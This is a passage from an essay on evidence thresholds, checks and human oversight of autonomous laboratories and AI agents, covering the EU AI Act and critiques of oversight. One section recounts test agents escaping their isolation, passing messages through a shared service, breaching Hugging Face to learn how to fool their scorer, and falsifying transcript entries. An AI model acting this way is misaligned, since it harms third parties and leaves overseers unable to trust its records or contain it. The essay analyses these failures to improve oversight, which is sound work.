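
A report needs only to be more likely true than false if the loss equals the gain, but at least 90% likely to be true if the loss is nine times the gain. On the overnight laboratory's list, *p* is 19/27, so acting without a check is worthwhile only while *L* is less than 19/8, or about 2.4, times *G*. The same entry can therefore justify another week of tests but not a press release.

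The operator has only an estimate of *p*, and this matters more if she acts on the whole list. If her estimate is too high, it is too high for all 27 reports, so she cannot expect the errors to cancel out.

### What a check is worth

Suppose a crystallographer can settle whether sample 14 is the target compound, at a cost of *K*. The operator would then act only if the report was true, which gains *pG* − *K* on average. How much the check improves matters depends on what she would have done without it:

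- If she would have acted anyway, the check saves her from the false reports, so it is worth buying when *K* < (1 − *p*)*L*.
- If she would have done nothing, the check lets her collect the gain from the true reports, so it is worth buying when *K* < *pG*.

The most she should pay is the smaller of these two amounts. If a true report is worth $10,000 to her, the figures are roughly these:

| Loss if the report is false | Average result of acting unchecked | Best choice without a check | Most she should pay for the check |
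|---|---|---|---|
| $5,000 | $5,600 gain | Act | $1,500 |
| $20,000 | $1,100 gain | Act | $5,900 |
| $50,000 | $7,800 loss | Do nothing | $7,000 |
| $200,000 | $52,200 loss | Do nothing | $7,000 |

The last two checks are worth the same because she would avoid either loss by doing nothing.

An inconclusive check is worth less than a conclusive one, and it is worth nothing if no result would change the operator's decision. With a possible loss of $50,000, she needs a predictive value of 83% before she acts. A second analysis program with independent errors would raise the predictive value from 70% to 96% for the reports it accepts, and acting only on those reports would gain an average of $5,200 for each report on the original list. If the second program repeated half of the first one's false positives, the predictive value would reach only 80%. She still should not act, and the program would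 not be worth paying for in this decision.

### Acting in stages

An operator who can undo an action or stop partway through needs less evidence to begin. Suppose the $50,000 pays for a long programme of tests on sample 14, and the first $5,000 buys a small batch that would show whether the report was false. She would then lose only $5,000 on a false report, and the predictive value she needs would fall from 83% to 33%.

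The first stage does not have to catch every false report. If it caught 80% of them and let every true report through, the average loss on a false report would be $5,000 plus a fifth of the remaining $45,000, or $14,000. The threshold would then be 58%, still below her 70%.

Some actions have no low-risk first stage. A test that uses up the whole powder sample leaves nothing to remeasure, and a published claim is hard to take back. *Nature* corrected the A-Lab paper about two years after publishing it, and by then the figure of 41 new compounds had been widely repeated.

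### Limits on what an apparatus may do alone

If the apparatus acts on its own results overnight, the operator cannot weigh each decision, but she can limit the possible loss in advance. For example, she can approve a campaign once, with a maximum number of measurements, and leave an AI agent to work within that limit.

*Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* tested the arrangement in a search for the best of six oxidant systems for making an azo compound, the type of molecule in many dyes. People mixed 28 small samples by hand, four of them controls. The agent chose the measurement order, interpreted the results and decided which measurements to repeat. Its instrument separates a mixture into its components and measures the mass of their molecules. The longest stretch without a message from the researcher lasted almost eight and a half hours, during which the agent submitted 13 samples and analysed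 16 results.

The agent made 465 requests to the software in its main workspace, and the software refused or deferred 12. The software blocked one because the researcher had not yet enabled the agent to run measurements, and the agent posted that request for her to review. The others included requests involving samples already in the queue, repeated requests and attempts to use a busy instrument. None of the 12 concerned chemistry, and the system did not check whether an experiment was hazardous or an interpretation was correct.

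Limits of this kind reduce *L* but do not change *p*. With a budget of 20 measurements at 15 minutes each, a badly mistaken agent can waste only about five hours of instrument time, but it could still name the wrong compound on every sample.

The evidence that the agent had named the right compound came from outside the agent. Three organic chemists reviewed the identification, and the researchers made a sample of the compound separately and found that it gave the same signals. The instrument maker's software also selected potassium permanganate, as the agent had. The researchers could verify the result this thoroughly because the compound was already known, unlike the overnight laboratory's targets.

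The limits could also be changed without a new approval. About 20 minutes after approving the campaign, the researcher decided to have every sample measured and raised the budget from 20 to 30. The interface had no way to amend an approved campaign, so the change was made directly in the database. It did no harm here, but anyone with the same access could have made a worse change. Nobody used the emergency stop during the campaign, so it is unknown whether it would have worked.

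A tight limit on measurements may do little harm. The researchers replayed the recorded data in 23 simulated campaigns with different limits. When the limit was eight or more, the agent always found the best sample, usually at about the seventh measurement, whereas a random order would take 14.5 on average. When it was allowed to measure all 28 samples, it worked through the plate in order and reached the best one only at the 21st. The replays used one plate, and only one campaign allowed all 28 measurements, so the pattern may not hold elsewhere.

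### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI believed it had isolated broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI published a technical report the following month. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can find and use security weaknesses, and OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure their full ability. It relied on isolation to keep the test safe. The agents had no direct internet access and were supposed to get software only through controlled internal services.

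OpenAI had inferred from the way it set up the network that the agents could not get out, much as the operators at Three Mile Island inferred from a command that a valve had shut. But the agents shared one of those services, and they used it to leave each other messages and eventually to reach the internet. An internal team noticed both in late May. What OpenAI learned after that, and how it responded, was as follows:

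| Date | What OpenAI learned | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| June 27 | An alert led responders to the test agents and their message board | Let the test continue |
| July 5 | Someone or something had taken administrator control of the shared service | Took it offline, fixed some weaknesses and resumed the tests on July 7 |
| July 16–17 | Hugging Face announced that it had suffered an intrusion | Asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
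| July 19 | A new alert showed unusual activity in its own systems | Began to investigate |
| July 20 | Files the agents had saved contained Hugging Face credentials | Told Hugging Face, stopped the test and cut network access |

The main intrusion took place between July 11 and 13, after OpenAI had resumed the tests but before it linked them to Hugging Face. That link depended on evidence from Hugging Face, which recognised two of the credentials as ones it had already replaced and had found traces of the same OpenAI service in its own investigation.

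By July 23, OpenAI reported that it had shut down all work with the family of internal research models mostly responsible, though it found and stopped one more version on July 29. On July 25 it halted all training and use of the main model and the models derived from it.

*OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Axios, 2026) stresses that the company missed or failed to act on several signals. The June 27 alert is the most instructive because the monitoring worked. Responders traced the activity to the right test and saw what the agents were doing, but the on-call staff advised that stopping was unnecessary. In early July, according to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response still did not appreciate the message board's importance. The optical designers at Perkin-Elmer were in a similar position because they did not know about the readings that contradicted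 their main test of the Hubble mirror.

The decision rule also applies to pausing. If a needless pause loses *C* and a justified one prevents a net loss of *H*, pausing is worthwhile when the chance of real trouble exceeds *C* / (*C* + *H*). Stopping a test for a day might waste some staff time and computing. If the net loss prevented were 99 times greater, any chance of trouble above 1% would justify stopping. The responders needed to know only that agents trained to exploit weaknesses were somewhere they were not supposed to be, not that the agents would attack another company.

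OpenAI has since adopted a rule closer to this. Staff who receive a severe alert are expected to pause the activity unless they can conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The rule will work only if severe alerts are rare enough for staff to take each one seriously. OpenAI also says that its present monitoring, which reads the models' written reasoning, would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. That is encouraging, but the company made this assessment already knowing what to look for.

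Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) provide some outside evidence in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, published by the evaluation organisation METR. They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to solve as intended. Those that joined the attack did so mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, so that they could fool it.

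Wijk and colleagues examined roughly 1,300 transcripts and found that about 7% contained false entries, in which an agent appeared to run one command but had run another. All the cases they saw were small trials, though they could have missed better-hidden ones. OpenAI states that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. The two statements are hard to reconcile, and an operator should not assume a transcript is accurate just because the agent was not supposed to be able to change it.

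OpenAI set the dates that the METR investigation covered, and OpenAI and METR agreed on its questions, which did not include how the company responded. OpenAI is therefore the only source for what its staff knew and when.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, makes human oversight a legal requirement for some systems. European Commission's *Article 14*, the official online text as amended in July 2026, covers "high-risk" systems, which developers must design so that people can oversee them in use. The category includes systems for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, as well as some AI in products that already fall under safety law. The person in charge must be able to:

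- understand the system's abilities and limits, monitor it and notice anomalies
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or override its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or similar control that brings it to a safe state.

The last four items are in the passage of the law that activeMind.legal reproduces. Most of the list is about judging the output, and only the last item is about stopping the machine. For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features, the Act also generally requires two people to confirm a match separately. Checking separately matters because pairs in the flight simulations missed as many events as individuals did.

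These duties were due to begin in August 2026 for the listed uses and in August 2027 for AI in regulated products. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, had postponed them to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028, respectively.

Most research systems fall outside Article 14. Article 2 of the Act exempts AI developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. It also exempts research and testing before a system reaches the market, except for tests in real-world conditions. An agent built only to run the overnight laboratory would therefore be exempt, and Article 14 would probably not have applied to OpenAI's internal tests. A general product that a laboratory uses for research does not qualify as research-only, but Article 14 would apply to it only if it were high-risk. The operator can still use the list, but in most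 cases her supplier will have no legal duty to follow it.

### Whether people can do what the law expects

The policy researcher Ben Green objects that people generally cannot perform the oversight that rules of this kind depend on. He reached this conclusion in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) by comparing 41 policies with the evidence on how people use automated advice. He also argues that the policies do harm, because an agency can defend a faulty algorithm by pointing to the person who is supposed to catch its mistakes. He proposes that agencies show in advance that the algorithm is suitable and that the proposed oversight works.

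The research on monitoring largely supports him. Article 14 of the AI Act requires that overseers be able to remain aware of automation bias, but in the flight simulations, training about the bias reduced only one of the two kinds of error. Laux and Ruschemeier add in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that the Act divides responsibility for the problem unevenly between the companies that supply a system and those that use it. A supplier can put a warning in the manual, but it does not decide how many cases an operator must review in an hour.

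The European Data Protection Supervisor listed 12 mistaken assumptions about oversight in its 2025 report, with a real case for each. The EDPS was concerned with decisions about people, but several of the assumptions would be just as easy to make in a laboratory:

| Mistaken assumption | Case |
|---|---|
| The system will hand over unusual cases | A British symptom checker failed to detect signs of heart attacks |
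| The overseer has the authority to decide | Advisers on an algorithm for England's 2020 exam grades could not change how the regulator used it |
| The overseer can override the system in practice | Polish employment advisers had too many cases, and some managers forbade overrides |
| Explanations improve oversight | Simple explanations of wrong advice led clinicians to choose worse treatments |
| The overseer knows what to do | Basque judges and police often lacked training to interpret a violence-risk score |
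| The overseer wants to catch errors | Australian welfare staff had targets that rewarded issuing debt notices quickly |
| Oversight can make up for a poor system | Doctors often lacked the time or knowledge to challenge a cancer program's unsafe advice |

These cases show how oversight can fail, but not how often it does. The failures also have different remedies. Training might have helped the Basque judges, but not the Polish advisers whose managers would not let them use their own judgement.

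### Who takes the blame

A person who cannot prevent a failure may still be blamed for it. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish called such a person a "moral crumple zone" in a 2019 paper of that name. Elish argues that the nearest human in an automated system absorbs the blame and so protects the technology and the company behind it, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. One of her examples is Three Mile Island, where early accounts focused on the operators' mistakes and gave less weight to the control panel and training that had misled them.

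A fatal crash in Arizona in 2018 fits her argument, though not perfectly. A self-driving Uber test car hit and killed a pedestrian while the safety driver watched a television programme on her phone, according to the EDPS. American accident investigators faulted the driver, but also faulted Uber for doing too little to keep its drivers attentive. Prosecutors found no basis for charging the company, while the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment. She had plainly neglected her job, but inattention is predictable when someone monitors a machine that seldom fails, and Uber could have planned for it.

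The overnight laboratory's operator could be in the same position if she signs a list of 27 successes. She would be responsible for eight false reports that she had no practical way to detect. It would be fairer for her to sign for what she did, such as "eight of 27 remeasured, chosen at random", and for the laboratory's managers to sign for the decision to rely on the rest.

### The case for a person who can stop the machine

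Green's objection is stronger against having a person certify each output as correct than against giving someone the power to stop the system, because stopping requires much less knowledge. An operator can see that the laboratory has reported twice its usual number of successes, and halt the next batch, without identifying the compound in vial 14. A needless halt usually delays the work by a few hours. Someone outside an automated system also needs to be able to intervene because the system may not detect a situation it cannot handle.

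The power to stop an experiment is of little use to an operator who does not know when to use it. The on-call staff at OpenAI could have recommended a halt on June 27 but did not. Setting triggers in advance, such as a failed known-answer test or an unexplained network connection, would help because the decision would not depend on how worried one person feels. Managers would also have to accept some false alarms without punishing the person who stopped the work.

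Stopping may also leave problems that someone has to fix. Wu, Vecina Tercero and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Resilient Self-Driving Laboratories through Telerobotic Interventions*, note that many autonomous laboratories are built on the assumption that automation is nearly perfect. They built controls that let a person remotely take over a robot arm with a camera on its wrist, and tested them on three faults: an interrupted transfer, a missing rack and a dropped vial. All three are visible on camera, but if a fault left no visible sign, the operator could at best use the arm to carry the vial to another instrument.

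A stop control needs testing like any other part of the apparatus. In the oxidant campaign, the emergency stop would have blocked new measurements but let the current one finish. That is harmless when the instrument is analysing a drop of liquid, but might not be when a furnace is overheating. The operator could raise a false alarm on a quiet night without warning the staff, time how long they take to halt the work, and check with a separate thermometer that the furnace has begun to cool.
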